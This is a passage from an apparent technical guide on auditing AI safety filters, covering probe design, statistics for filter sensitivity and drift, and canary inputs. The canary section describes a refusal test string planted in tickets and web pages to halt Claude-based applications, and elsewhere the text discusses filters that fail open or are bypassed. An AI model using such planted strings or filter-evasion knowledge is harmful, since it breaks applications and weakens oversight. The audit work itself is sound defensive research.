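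When responses don't label the source of a refusal, the auditor has to infer it from behaviour. In *Behind the Refusal*, Hackett and Garraghan (2026) used response codes, wording and timing to distinguish filter blocks from model refusals, with an average F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of 98%.

### Denials that the user never sees

Labels are least useful when the product replaces a denial with an answer. Anthropic lets customers have a denied request retried automatically on another of its models, which it says can usually answer it. Its documentation recommends this "instead of surfacing a refusal to the user". The response sent to the customer's program includes the name of the model that answered and a marker for the handoff. For about an hour afterwards, the service may send turns of the conversation straight to the fallback model. Those turns have no handoff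 marker, because no model declined them, but the usage record still shows the fallback.

What the end user sees depends on the app. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company's own apps switch models by default, show a notice and label the answer. Another company's app can omit all of that. Suppose its filter denies 78 of 100 harmful probes and the fallback model replies to 70 of those 78 without a notice. A regulator using the app would see at most eight filter denials and might conclude that the filter was close to useless. The replies might be harmless, since the fallback model has its own safeguards, but the regulator would learn little about the filter from them.

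The ChatGPT routing that users complained about in September 2025 similarly hid its verdicts. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI did not notify users when ChatGPT switched models. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the routing worked message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. An auditor could therefore check for a switch, but would have to suspect one already and ask after every message.

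### Taking the model out of the test

The cleanest way to separate the filter's denials from the model's refusals is to test the filter without a model. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) describes a service that checks any text against a customer's configured guardrail and calls no model, so every denial comes from the filter. A customer can submit harmful probes and harmless controls to measure directly how well the filter tells them apart.

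The result applies to the filter as called in the test. It doesn't show that the live product calls the filter or passes it the right text. A guardrail could catch every prompt attack in a standalone test and miss them all in the product if the developer left out the input tags that AWS requires for some calls. A regulator would also need the customer's cooperation, since the test runs on the customer's configuration.

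An auditor can instead send the same probes to the model with and without the filter. If the product refuses a share *R* of harmful probes and the model alone refuses *r*, then

(*R* − *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)

is the filter's sensitivity on the probes that the model would have answered. This holds even if the filter and the model tend to refuse the same requests. With the cautious model from earlier, (0.98 − 0.91) ÷ 0.09 gives 78%. But in a test of 100 probes, that figure rests on nine answers without the filter and two with it. Two more answers in the filtered run would bring it down to 56%.

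The measure can also be near zero for a filter that works. Placed in front of InternVL3, Llama Guard 3 denied 81 of 100 text requests without reducing the number of harmful answers. The comparison would correctly show that the filter added nothing to that model on those requests, but an auditor would be wrong to call the filter vacuous.

An unfiltered model can be hard to obtain. When Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 through Anthropic's service, the provider's own filter returned empty responses to 82–93% of one kind of disguised request, whichever defence they had added, so even their "no defence" condition was filtered. Models can also change between the two runs. Across 18 conditions tested on more than one day, the rate of harmful answers moved by up to ten points with nothing deliberately changed, so an auditor should run the filtered and unfiltered versions at the same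 time.

### Probes that the model would answer

An auditor who cannot remove the model can choose probes that the model would probably answer but the filter should deny. If the model refuses only 2% of such probes, a single refusal favours a filter with 78% sensitivity over a vacuous one by a likelihood ratio of about 39. With the cautious model, it would take about 50 refusals to provide as much evidence.

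Company-specific rules are a good source of these probes. AWS's filter can enforce banned topics, blocked words and limits on personal data, and a general-purpose model has no particular reason to refuse a question about investments or a message containing a competitor's name. The probes are also harmless to send. However, the auditor has to know the company's rules, and the developer may have told the model to follow them too, in which case the model itself might refuse.

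A denial of this kind shows that at least one part of the filter is running. A blocked-word list can work while the classifier for violent content is switched off, so the auditor still needs probes for each type of harm the filter is supposed to catch.

### When the whole product is what matters

Zhang and colleagues accept that a product whose filter contributes nothing may still be safe because of its model. For a buyer who will use one fixed combination of model and filter, the rate of harmful answers from the whole product is the right thing to measure, provided the test covers the languages and formats that users will send. The buyer also needs to count refusals of harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues also compared defences on five commercially hosted models. On the Gemini models among them, 74–100% of harmless requests with an irrelevant image attached were refused under the defence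 with the best safety scores, which wrapped safety instructions around each request.

Such a test is no longer enough when the model changes. A company that tested InternVL3 with WildGuard on image requests would have seen 7 harmful answers in 100. If it then switched to Pixtral and kept the same filter, it would see 59 in 100, with no sign of the increase in the earlier test.

The filter's own contribution also matters when a vendor sells the filter separately. AWS says customers can use a guardrail with any text or image model on its platform, so a buyer needs to know what the filter does with a permissive model as well as a cautious one. A company may also rely on the filter as a backup in case someone gets the model to ignore its safety training. A filter that denies nothing provides no such backup, however often the model refuses in ordinary tests.

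## Probing with inputs whose correct verdict is known

An auditor who can tell the filter's denials from the model's refusals can start measuring the filter by sending it harmful and harmless probes and comparing the share of each that it denies. Most mistakes happen before this, when the auditor writes the probes and decides which ones the filter should deny.

### From a written policy to a set of probes

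The probes must follow the provider's stated policy, or the auditor will blame the filter for missing things it was never meant to catch. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested a ProtectAI detector that caught none of the plainly harmful requests. ProtectAI had trained it to detect prompt injection (instructions planted in a text to hijack an AI model) rather than requests for forbidden content.

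Once the policy is clear, the auditor lists the kinds of content it covers and writes probes for each. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) did this for hate speech filters in *HateCheck*, using functional tests, a software engineering method in which each test checks one specific behaviour. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate, and settled on 29 tests, 18 for kinds of hateful statement and 11 for kinds of harmless statement. They left out humour because people disagree too much about when a joke is hateful.

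The harmless items closely match the hateful ones. For example, "I hate immigrants" becomes "I love immigrants". A filter that reacts to the word "immigrants" will treat both sentences alike, whereas a question about the weather would never expose the problem.

Testing closely matched harmful and harmless inputs can reveal a failure that an average hides. In December 2020, Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective, a comment filter from Google's Jigsaw unit. Among statements containing profanity, it flagged 100% of the hateful ones and 2% of the harmless ones. Among statements containing a negation, it flagged 96.4% of the hateful ones and 96.2% of the harmless ones, such as "No Muslim deserves to die". The gap between the two rates was 98 percentage points for profanity and 0.2 points for negation.

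Another commercial filter, SiftNinja, flagged 9.0% of the hateful items and 13.4% of the harmless ones, so its discrimination was below zero. Its verdicts still clearly depended on the content, so it wasn't vacuous. It flagged half of the hateful uses of slurs and about 81% of the harmless items in which members of a group reclaim a slur, but it let most other hate through.

An audit in several languages has to adapt its test cases as well as translate them. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages and dropped the cases on reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalent.

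### Labelling and sending

Several people should label each probe independently, and the auditor should fix the labels before sending any probes. Otherwise the auditor may be tempted to dismiss a probe the filter missed as ambiguous. Röttger and colleagues had five trained annotators label each of their 3,901 items. Agreement was 0.93 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On 22 items, fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label. The researchers removed those items and all others built from the same templates, 173 in total.

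Testing the filter only on inputs whose correct verdict is known makes the labels more reliable but the test easier. The test excludes content that people disagree about, so the score applies only to clear cases.

The auditor then shuffles the harmful and harmless probes together. If the harmful probes all went out on Monday and the harmless ones on Tuesday, and the filter was updated on Monday night, the two groups would test different versions of it. Shuffling also spreads the effect of an outage over both groups. Each probe needs a new conversation so that earlier messages can't affect the verdict. The auditor should decide beforehand how to count errors and timeouts. If a filter fails open, a harmful probe that gets through during a timeout counts as a miss.

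### A worked example

Suppose an auditor sends 200 harmful probes and 200 harmless ones, and the filter denies 150 of the harmful probes and 10 of the harmless ones. On these probes, its sensitivity is 75%, its false-positive rate is 5%, and its discrimination, the difference between the two, is 70 points.

Another 400 probes of the same kinds would give slightly different figures, so the auditor should report intervals. Wilson's method works well even when the observed share is close to 0 or 1. For a share *p* of *n* probes, the 95% interval is

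(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

This gives about 69% to 80% for the sensitivity and 3% to 9% for the false-positive rate. For discrimination, the auditor can combine the uncertainty of the two rates, *s* and *f*, each measured on *n* probes:

standard error = √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *f*(1 − *f*)/*n*)

Here the standard error is 3.4 points, and going 1.96 standard errors either way gives an interval of about 63 to 77 points.

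A filter that always allows could not have produced these results. A filter that denied 40% of inputs at random would also deny about 160 inputs, but these results are more than 10⁵⁰ times as probable from a filter with a sensitivity of 75% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

The same data are much weaker evidence about small differences. The results favour 75% and 5% over the 78% and 2% used earlier for a working filter by about 43 to 1, almost entirely because of the extra false positives. The auditor shouldn't conclude from this that the vendor exaggerated, because harmless probes written to resemble harmful ones are harder to classify than ordinary traffic. A filter could deny 5% of those probes while denying 2% of what customers send.

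### Near-copies

All of these calculations treat the probes as independent. Auditors often produce probes in bulk by filling in templates, and the variants, like the reworded requests mentioned earlier, tend to share a verdict. If *n* probes come in groups of *m* variants, and the verdicts within a group have correlation *r*, the test carries as much information as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent probes. With *r* = 0 every probe counts in full, and with *r* = 1 each group counts as one probe. Three hundred probes built from 30 templates, with *r* = 0.5, are worth 300 ÷ 5.5, or about 55. If the 200 harmful probes in the worked example came from 20 templates with the same correlation, they would be worth about 36, and the interval for sensitivity would widen to between 59% and 86%.

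Writing more templates helps much more than adding variants of existing ones. At the same correlation, 300 probes, two from each of 150 templates, would give as much information as 200 independent probes.

An auditor can estimate *r* from the verdicts. If the filter denies a share *p* of the probes, two variants from the same group get different verdicts with probability

2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)

When *p* is 75% and about 19% of such pairs disagree, *r* is 0.5.

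The correlation depends on the filter as well as the probes. Of the original HateCheck items, 3,495 came from 460 templates, and many of these items differ only in the group they name. Perspective scored between 79% and 81% for every group, which suggests that changing the name rarely changed its verdict. One of the research models that Röttger and colleagues tested scored 35% on the items about women and about 70% for each of the other groups. Testing that model with only one version of each template could have missed this weakness.

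### Five commercial moderation services

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. The services are classifiers that a developer calls directly, so no main model added its own refusals. The researchers used four public test sets balanced between hateful and harmless items. They ran the main comparison twice, a few months apart, with consistent results.

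The table gives results for two of the sets. Civil Comments consists of long, mostly explicit comments, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on stereotypes and implied hate. Discrimination is in percentage points, and all figures are rounded.

| Service | Civil Comments: sensitivity | Civil Comments: false positives | Civil Comments: discrimination | SBIC: sensitivity | SBIC: false positives | SBIC: discrimination |
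|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 92% | 8% | 84 | 75% | 13% | 62 |
| Perspective | 79% | 3% | 76 | 45% | 22% | 23 |
| OpenAI | 74% | 17% | 57 | 47% | 9% | 38 |
| Microsoft | 72% | 20% | 52 | 58% | 32% | 26 |
| Google | 98% | 58% | 40 | 78% | 50% | 27 |

Google's service would have ranked first on both sets in an audit with only hateful probes, but it ranks last on Civil Comments and near the bottom on SBIC when harmless items are included.

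Google's service also flagged nearly everything in one part of a third dataset, ToxiGen, which is partly machine-written. It flagged 385 of 400 items about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. Even if it caught all 200 hateful items, it must have flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones, so its flag rate for hateful items was at most 7.5 percentage points higher than its rate for harmless ones.

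Perspective had a different problem on ToxiGen. It flagged only 25% of the hateful items and 1% of the harmless ones, but it scored a randomly chosen hateful item above a randomly chosen harmless one 83% of the time (an AUC of 0.83, where guessing would give 0.5). The classifier could tell many of the items apart, but the threshold let most of the hateful ones through. An auditor who sees only verdicts cannot distinguish this from a poor classifier, though a customer who can change the threshold could do so by testing other settings.

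### Errors in the auditor's own labels

Some apparent mistakes by a filter are mistakes in the labels. Suppose a share *a* of the probes labelled harmful are really harmless, and a share *b* of those labelled harmless are really harmful. If the filter is no more likely to agree with a wrong label than with a right one for the same kind of content, then

measured discrimination = (1 − *a* − *b*) × true discrimination

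If 10% of the labels on each side are wrong, a filter with a true sensitivity of 75% and a true false-positive rate of 5% would appear to have 68% and 12%. Its discrimination, the gap between the two rates, would fall from 70 points to 56. Even a perfect filter would score only 80. Careless labelling of this kind can therefore make a good filter look worse than it is, but it won't make a vacuous filter look as if it works, because that filter would still score zero on average.

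The formula fails when the label errors correlate with the filter's errors. If the auditor saves money by having another AI classifier label the probes, and that classifier was trained on data similar to the filter's, both may miss the same harmful inputs. The classifier then labels those inputs "harmless", so the filter's misses count as correct verdicts and its measured score rises.

Hartmann and colleagues checked a random 5% of the services' apparent errors on two of the test sets. Depending on the service, coders judged that 2–13% of the supposed false positives were hateful and that 7–12% of the supposed misses were harmless. They were unsure about a further 9–18%.

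Before correcting wrong labels and recalculating the filter's score, an auditor needs to review a random sample of all the probes, including those where the filter and the label agree. If the auditor reviews only the disagreements, every correction raises the filter's score, while wrong labels that match its verdict stay in place.

### The Canadian audit of chatbots

*Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tested four chatbots in English and French on six of the seven kinds of harm listed in a Canadian bill, leaving out child sexual abuse material because of its legal status. It covered seven systems: the consumer app and the developer interface for each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and the app for Meta AI, which had no developer interface. It tried ten harmful goals three times each per language on every system, for a total of 420 multi-turn conversations. In 145 of them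 (35%), the chatbot generated the harmful content in full.

| Product | English | French | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, app | 70% | 63% | 67% |
| Gemini, developer interface | 77% | 47% | 62% |
| ChatGPT, developer interface | 67% | 57% | 62% |
| ChatGPT, app | 33% | 43% | 38% |
| Claude, app | 10% | 3% | 7% |
| Meta AI, app | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| Claude, developer interface | 0% | 3% | 2% |

These results are for whole products, so they don't measure the sensitivity of any filter. Claude's low rates came mostly from the model's own refusals. ChatGPT's app did better than its developer interface, but the two ran different models, so Steel and colleagues could not separate the effect of the models from that of any added protection.

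The audit by Steel and colleagues had no harmless controls. This matters for Meta AI, whose classifier blocked 87% of the conversations, mostly at the harmless opening message. They acknowledge that a product can look safe in their test by being so restrictive that it is useless.

Another audit did check for unnecessary refusals. AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* describes how a testing firm sent an insurer's chatbot 10,000 ordinary questions, 100,000 less typical ones and 50,000 hostile ones. The testers saw only the final answers, as a member of the public would, and found that the chatbot often refused reasonable questions about safety.

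The three runs of each Canadian test are also correlated probes. In 27% of the 140 sets of three, the runs disagreed about whether the product had produced the harmful content. By the formula for disagreeing pairs, that implies a correlation of about 0.6, so the 420 conversations provide about as much information as 190 independent ones. Much of this correlation reflects the large differences between products. For Gemini alone, where half of the sets disagreed, the correlation is about 0.28.

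The correlation weakens the most striking language result, the 30-point gap between English and French on Gemini's developer interface. Steel and colleagues consider this gap too large to be noise. It would be about 2.4 standard errors if the 30 conversations in each language were independent, but allowing for the correlation reduces it to about 1.9, just below the usual threshold of 1.96. It is also the largest of seven such comparisons, and the previous version of the same Gemini model showed almost no gap (57% in English and 60% in French). The evidence that Gemini's developer interface is safer in French is therefore fairly weak, unlike the overwhelming evidence that Gemini and Claude differ.

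### Why public test sets flatter a filter

A provider can download a public test set as easily as an auditor can. If the items end up in the filter's training data, the filter may have memorised the correct verdicts. It can also learn the style of a test set without having seen the exact items. Jigsaw reports AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective on its own test data. Hartmann and colleagues measured 0.97 on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw published, but only 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three sets they tested.

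Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten openly available filters on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall score, with an accuracy of 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones.

Part of that drop comes from the mix of prompts. About 62% of the public prompts were harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones, so the accuracy of a filter that allows everything would have fallen from 38% to 7%. Sensitivity, the share of harmful prompts caught, is a fairer comparison. Young's totals imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones, so most of the drop reflects worse detection.

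Memorisation is only one possible cause. Young wrote the new prompts in styles expected to get past filters, so they are harder as well as newer. Some of the labels are also debatable. One published example of a hard-to-detect prompt asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away access), and many labellers would call that harmless. Young acknowledges that the results can't prove contamination.

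It would be a mistake to judge filters only by how little their scores drop on new prompts, although Young recommends this as the main criterion. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%, and a filter that denied half of all prompts at random would have no drop.

Nobody seems to have repeated Young's test exactly, but Fomin studied the same problem with a cleaner design. Fomin trained simple classifiers to detect harmful prompts and prompt attacks, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 items. For one underlying model, the AUC was 0.996 on new items from datasets used in training, but 0.912 on items from a dataset kept entirely out of training. Across four underlying models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

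Eleven of the datasets contained only harmful or only harmless items, so the classifiers could use an item's source as a shortcut to the right verdict. A separate classifier could identify the source 96.6% of the time. Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop, though, since removing the ones Fomin identified barely changed the scores.

A more dramatic result, from *GuardNet* (2026), is probably misleading. The paper reports that a ProtectAI detector had an F1 score of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on a set it had never seen, and treats this as evidence of memorisation. The unseen set came from JailbreakBench, whose harmful items are mostly plain requests for harmful content. Fomin found that what appears to be the same detector catches none of these requests, which it was never trained to catch. It may have scored zero mainly because the test didn't match what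 it was built to detect.

Public sets do not always produce high scores either. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, ran three open filters on 13 public datasets and found average miss rates of 46% to 59%, with false-positive rates of 6% to 10%. Qwen3Guard, one of the three, had a sensitivity of 54%. The same filter therefore catches about 90%, 54% or 30% of harmful items depending on who chose them, so a vendor allowed to pick the test set can choose among those figures.

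An auditor should therefore write new probes, keep them unpublished and replace them regularly, because a provider can keep whatever the auditor sends.

### Beyond the sampled inputs

A good score shows that the filter can tell harmful inputs from harmless ones for the kinds of input in the test. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing one of their tests shows only the absence of one particular weakness.

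Real traffic contains blatant and subtle harmful requests in different proportions from the test set. Suppose a filter catches 90% of blatant requests and 30% of subtle ones. An audit with equal numbers of each would report a sensitivity of 60%. If nine in ten of users' harmful requests are subtle, the filter catches only 36% of all harmful requests. The auditor can recalculate sensitivity for any mix, but only the provider or its customers are likely to know the real mix, and even they may not if privacy rules prevent them from reading the messages.

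Faulkner and colleagues trained a second AI model to predict whether each of a filter's verdicts was correct, so that no person would have to read the traffic. The model's predictions helped identify the verdicts most likely to be wrong, but its predicted probabilities were too unreliable on unfamiliar data to estimate the filter's overall accuracy.

Determined attackers are a harder case, because they keep trying until something works. If a filter catches 75% of harmful requests and attempts are independent, an attacker has a 76% chance of getting at least one request through in five attempts and a 94% chance in ten. Real attackers also learn from each denial, which a fixed list of probes doesn't reproduce.

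The score also describes the system only at the time of the test. When Google released a new version of Gemini during the Canadian audit, Steel and colleagues repeated the developer-interface tests. The overall rate of harmful output rose only slightly, from 58% to 62%, but the rate for self-harm fell from 10 of 12 conversations to 4 of 12, and the rate for cyberbullying rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6.

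Finally, the score may not hold for accounts unlike those used in the test. Steel and colleagues used free accounts with no earlier conversations, and ChatGPT's app gave those accounts a smaller model 93% of the time. They warn that filter thresholds and the choice of model may vary with the account, the region and the time of day. A paying customer in another country could therefore be using a different model or filter threshold from the ones tested.

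## Canary inputs

An auditor can check whether a filter is still running after the initial test by repeatedly sending a few fixed inputs, called canary inputs, and watching for verdicts that change. A published canary is a string that every filter of a certain type is supposed to deny, so anyone can use it as a check. A secret canary looks like an ordinary request, and only the auditor has a record of its correct verdict. Published canaries are easier to use but provide much weaker evidence.

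### Test strings for antivirus and spam filters

The best-known published canary is the EICAR test file for antivirus software, named after the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research. Its 68 characters of plain text also form a working program for DOS, an old operating system. According to EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile*, the program only prints a message identifying itself and contains no fragment of a virus. EICAR compares testing with a real virus to setting fire to an office dustbin to check the smoke detector.

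Antivirus researchers wrote the file in the early 1990s. They used only characters found on a keyboard, so that a helpdesk worker could dictate it over the telephone, as the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) explains in *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016).

Spam filters have a similar test line called the GTUBE (Generic Test for Unsolicited Bulk Email). *The GTUBE*, from the free spam filter Apache SpamAssassin, asks makers of spam filters to add a rule that reacts to this 68-byte line. The line is meaningless text, so it does no harm if it gets through. SpamAssassin offers it only for checking that a filter is installed correctly and detecting spam. Its *Test spam mail (GTUBE)* (2003) tells users to send the test message from outside their own network, presumably so that it takes the same route as real spam.

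Neither string measures how much real malware or spam a product catches. AMTSO states that detecting the EICAR file doesn't prove that an antivirus program detects any real viruses, or even that it is configured properly. Under the 2003 definition, a scanner needs to check only that a file starts with the 68 characters, has nothing but blank characters after them and is no longer than 128 bytes. Some products were looser, including one known to Abrams (1999) that reacted to the first 30 characters alone. The stricter definition came after a worm that began with the EICAR string, which many products mistook for the harmless test file.

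AMTSO also describes a test file, CloudCar, for antivirus products that rely on a remote server. Each vendor makes its own version, which its product must detect when online and ignore when offline. A detection therefore shows that the product is reaching its server. A similar test for an AI filter could reveal an outage during which the filter fails open.

### Anthropic's test string

Anthropic used to document a string that made Claude's answers stop as though a classifier had denied them. Developers could use it to test how their applications handled refusals without writing a request that broke Anthropic's rules. When a classifier cut off an answer, the application received no message to show the user and had to remove the refused turn before the conversation could continue.

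The string also worked in text from outsiders. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, warned that an attacker could plant it in a support ticket, a wiki page or a shared chat and halt any application that passed the text to Claude. Many applications resend the whole conversation with each new message, so one planted copy could block every later answer until somebody removed it.

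*The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026), written in the voice of an automated agent, describes how someone put the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page. Each time the agent's scheduled program fetched the page, the session ended. In *Blocking Claude*, Aphyr describes adding the string to every page of a blog to keep Claude from reading it. Aphyr's tests showed two ways a canary can fail even when the filter works. Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching the current one, and it reacted to the string only when the page formatted it as code.

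By 13 May 2026, Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* no longer contained the string, and Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched the behaviour by that month. Anthropic's current guide to refusals contains no replacement. Developers now have to simulate a refusal in their own code or send input that the classifiers will actually block.

AI companies do not seem to have agreed on a common test string like EICAR's. An AWS customer can make a private one by adding an invented word to the guardrail's list of blocked words, but this would not test the guardrail's classifiers.

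### What a published canary proves

Suppose a provider builds a hollow filter, which denies the published test string and allows everything else. Suppose also that glitches such as timeouts let 1% of canaries through, and that the auditor has chosen a secret canary that a working filter reliably denies. The table compares the hollow filter with a working one and with a dead or bypassed one.

| State of the filter | Chance of denying the published string | Chance of denying the secret canary |
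|---|---|---|
| Working | 99% | 99% |
| Hollow | 99% | 0% |
| Dead or bypassed | 0% | 0% |

If the published string is denied, the request reached a component that can deny requests, so the filter was running and had not been bypassed at that moment. But a working filter and a hollow one that blocks little else are equally likely to deny the string, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, however often the auditor sends it.

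An allowed string is much stronger evidence. A working filter allows the string 1% of the time and a dead or bypassed one always does, so this result is 100 times as likely if the filter is dead or bypassed. This assumes the filter is supposed to recognise the string. AMTSO's *Verify if your desktop security software detects drive-by downloads of malware* tries to download the EICAR file to the user's computer. If the download succeeds, AMTSO concludes that the antivirus program is misconfigured or doesn't follow industry best practice.

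Some good antivirus products ignore the EICAR test string. According to MakeUseOf's *What Is the EICAR Test File*, Malwarebytes does not always flag it, and the company said in 2016 that detecting it proves nothing about effectiveness against real threats. If 10% of working filters don't support a test string, a working filter allows it about 11% of the time, and the likelihood ratio falls from 100 to about 9. An auditor who has already seen the same filter deny the string can rule out lack of support.

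A secret canary is better than a public one at exposing a filter that only blocks known test strings, because the provider doesn't know the secret string. However, secret canaries can't measure sensitivity. The auditor picks requests that the filter reliably denies, so a 99% denial rate on them is weak evidence of how often it denies other harmful requests. The auditor also needs harmless canaries to detect whether the filter has started denying everything.

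### Catching intermittent failures

Repeating one probe reveals little about how a filter handles other content, but it can reveal whether the filter runs every time. If a share *q* of requests skips the filter, and each request is equally likely to be affected, the chance that at least one of *n* harmful canaries gets through is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If 2% of requests skip the filter, sending 100 canaries gives an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of exposing the problem, compared with 2% for a single canary.

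A 2025 fault at Anthropic gives an idea of how rare such failures can be. It affected the models, not the filters, but a filter could fail in the same way. InfoQ (2025) reports that a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a summary of Anthropic's account, the error sent requests to servers set up for a different version of the model, and the share of requests affected varied greatly between platforms. The table shows how many canaries an auditor would need for a 95% chance of catching a filter failure at each of these rates.

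| Platform and time | Share of requests affected | Canaries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, worst hour | 16% | 18 |
| Anthropic, at first | 0.8% | 373 |
| Amazon Bedrock, peak | 0.18% | 1,663 |
| Google Cloud | under 0.0004% | over 740,000 |

Customers had been sending far more requests than this, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that the faults of that period went undetected for weeks. A somewhat worse answer is hard to recognise as a fault. A canary has a known correct verdict, so an auditor can see a failure immediately.

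The routing was also "sticky", meaning once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too. This breaks the assumption that every request is equally likely to be affected. If a filter failure affected every request from 2% of accounts and no others, 100 canaries from one account would have only a 2% chance of exposing it. Sending one canary from each of 100 accounts would bring the chance back to 87%.

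Canaries sent every half hour would detect any complete outage lasting longer than half an hour, but a hundred sent in one minute would miss an outage that began an hour later.

### Telling a change from chance

A filter can also drift, gradually becoming stricter or looser while it keeps running, and providers don't always announce such changes. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that the makers of Perspective, the comment filter discussed earlier, said they could not notify users of every update and that scores might change without warning. The paper recommends scoring a fixed control set each time researchers evaluate a new model, and rescoring the earlier models if the control scores have changed.

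A system can also return different verdicts on the same input without having changed. Dai, Lurie and colleagues repeatedly submitted 3,121 Wikipedia articles to several AI models and to OpenAI's separate moderation classifier (*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, 2025). The classifier's results stayed constant between public updates, but for 5.55% of the articles, GPT-4.1 sometimes repeated the text and sometimes refused.

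When GPT-4.1 began refusing more articles about abortion in September 2025, Dai and colleagues submitted four articles another 100 times each. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated control. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that article in the regular checks. At that rate, two single runs would disagree 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25) even if the system had not changed. Dai and colleagues concluded that refusals had probably increased, but that auditors need repeated runs to tell whether the refusal rate has changed.

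An auditor can separate a change from chance by comparing the same items before and after and counting only the verdicts that flipped. Suppose a filter denies 100 of 200 canaries in March and 90 in April. Treated as two separate samples, the results differ by about one standard error, which could easily be chance. But suppose 12 canaries went from denied to allowed and two went the other way. If nothing had changed, each flip would be equally likely to go in either direction, and the chance of 12 or more of the 14 going from denied to allowed would be

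(91 + 14 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁴ = 0.65%

If a looser filter would send four in five flips in that direction, the result favours loosening over chance by about 45 to 1.

This calculation needs a baseline that the auditor did not use to choose the canaries. If the auditor picks items because the filter denied them once, some will be items the filter usually allows, and these will tend to flip to "allow" on the next run. The auditor should choose the canaries first, then run them again for the baseline.

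The direction of a change does not show whether the filter got worse. *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (jaehyung1.lee, 2026), the customer's complaint on Microsoft's forum, gives two examples, both requests in Korean, one for the latest IT news and one for news about Yemen. Microsoft's filter had rated both as high-severity violence and blocked them. It later rated them as low and let them through, although the customer had not changed any settings. Two examples noticed because they had changed are weak statistical evidence, but a fall from high to low is larger than the variation expected from an item near the threshold.

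Both requests look harmless, so Microsoft may have corrected a mistake. Harmful canaries could have helped show whether it had. If the filter still denied them, the change was probably an improvement, but if it now allowed them too, the filter had become looser. A Microsoft moderator supplied settings that blocked the prompts in question, and the customer accepted this, but the public answer doesn't explain the original change.

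Clearly harmful requests are the best canaries for detecting a bypass because a working filter blocks them consistently, but borderline requests are better for detecting drift because a small change in the filter can flip their verdicts. Chauvin and colleagues show mathematically that when a language model's output has almost no randomness, small changes to the model affect the output most on inputs where two possible first words are nearly tied. Their method finds such inputs by submitting each candidate three times and keeping those that get different answers. It detects changes at a thirtieth of the cost of comparable methods. They tested models, not filters, but a request just above a filter's threshold should be similarly sensitive.

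If the provider returns a score or severity grade, the auditor can see it change before any verdict does. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 AI services every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next words and found 37 suspected changes.

### Keeping canaries useful

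Like any other probe, a secret canary becomes less useful if the provider trains the filter on it. If a provider offers not to store or train on a customer's traffic, the auditor should accept, although the auditor cannot verify compliance from outside. Auditors should also avoid reporting mistakes on canaries they want to reuse. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, for example, invites customers to report wrongly blocked requests and says that this feedback helps improve the filters.

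Canaries need replacing, but replacing the whole set at once would leave no items to compare before and after. An auditor could replace a quarter each month, which leaves three quarters for comparison. Keeping some canaries unsent also helps. If the filter denies 98% of the old canaries after six months but only 78% of previously unsent ones chosen the same way, it has probably learned the old ones.

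Identical requests can also miss the filter because of stored results. Anthropic's automatic fallback, described earlier, identifies a conversation by a hash of its text. If the fallback has sent a canary to another model within the past hour or so, it may send an identical canary straight to that model. Anthropic sets safeguards separately for each model, so the repeated canary might not test the intended filter. The auditor can turn off the fallback or wait more than an hour between repeats.

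The canaries should cover the regions, languages and product versions that customers use. The auditor's software also has to recognise the form that denials take in each language. Dai and colleagues found that DeepSeek's chatbot sometimes refused English requests with a written apology but returned an error code for Chinese ones.

Ten regions, five languages and three versions make 150 combinations. Sending one harmful canary a day to each would reveal on the first day any combination where the filter had stopped working entirely. It would also have a 95% chance each day of catching a failure that affected 2% of requests in every combination. If that failure occurred in only one combination, the auditor would need 149 days to have a 95% chance of catching it, so the combinations with the most users or the greatest risk should get more canaries.

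## What allow and deny rates reveal

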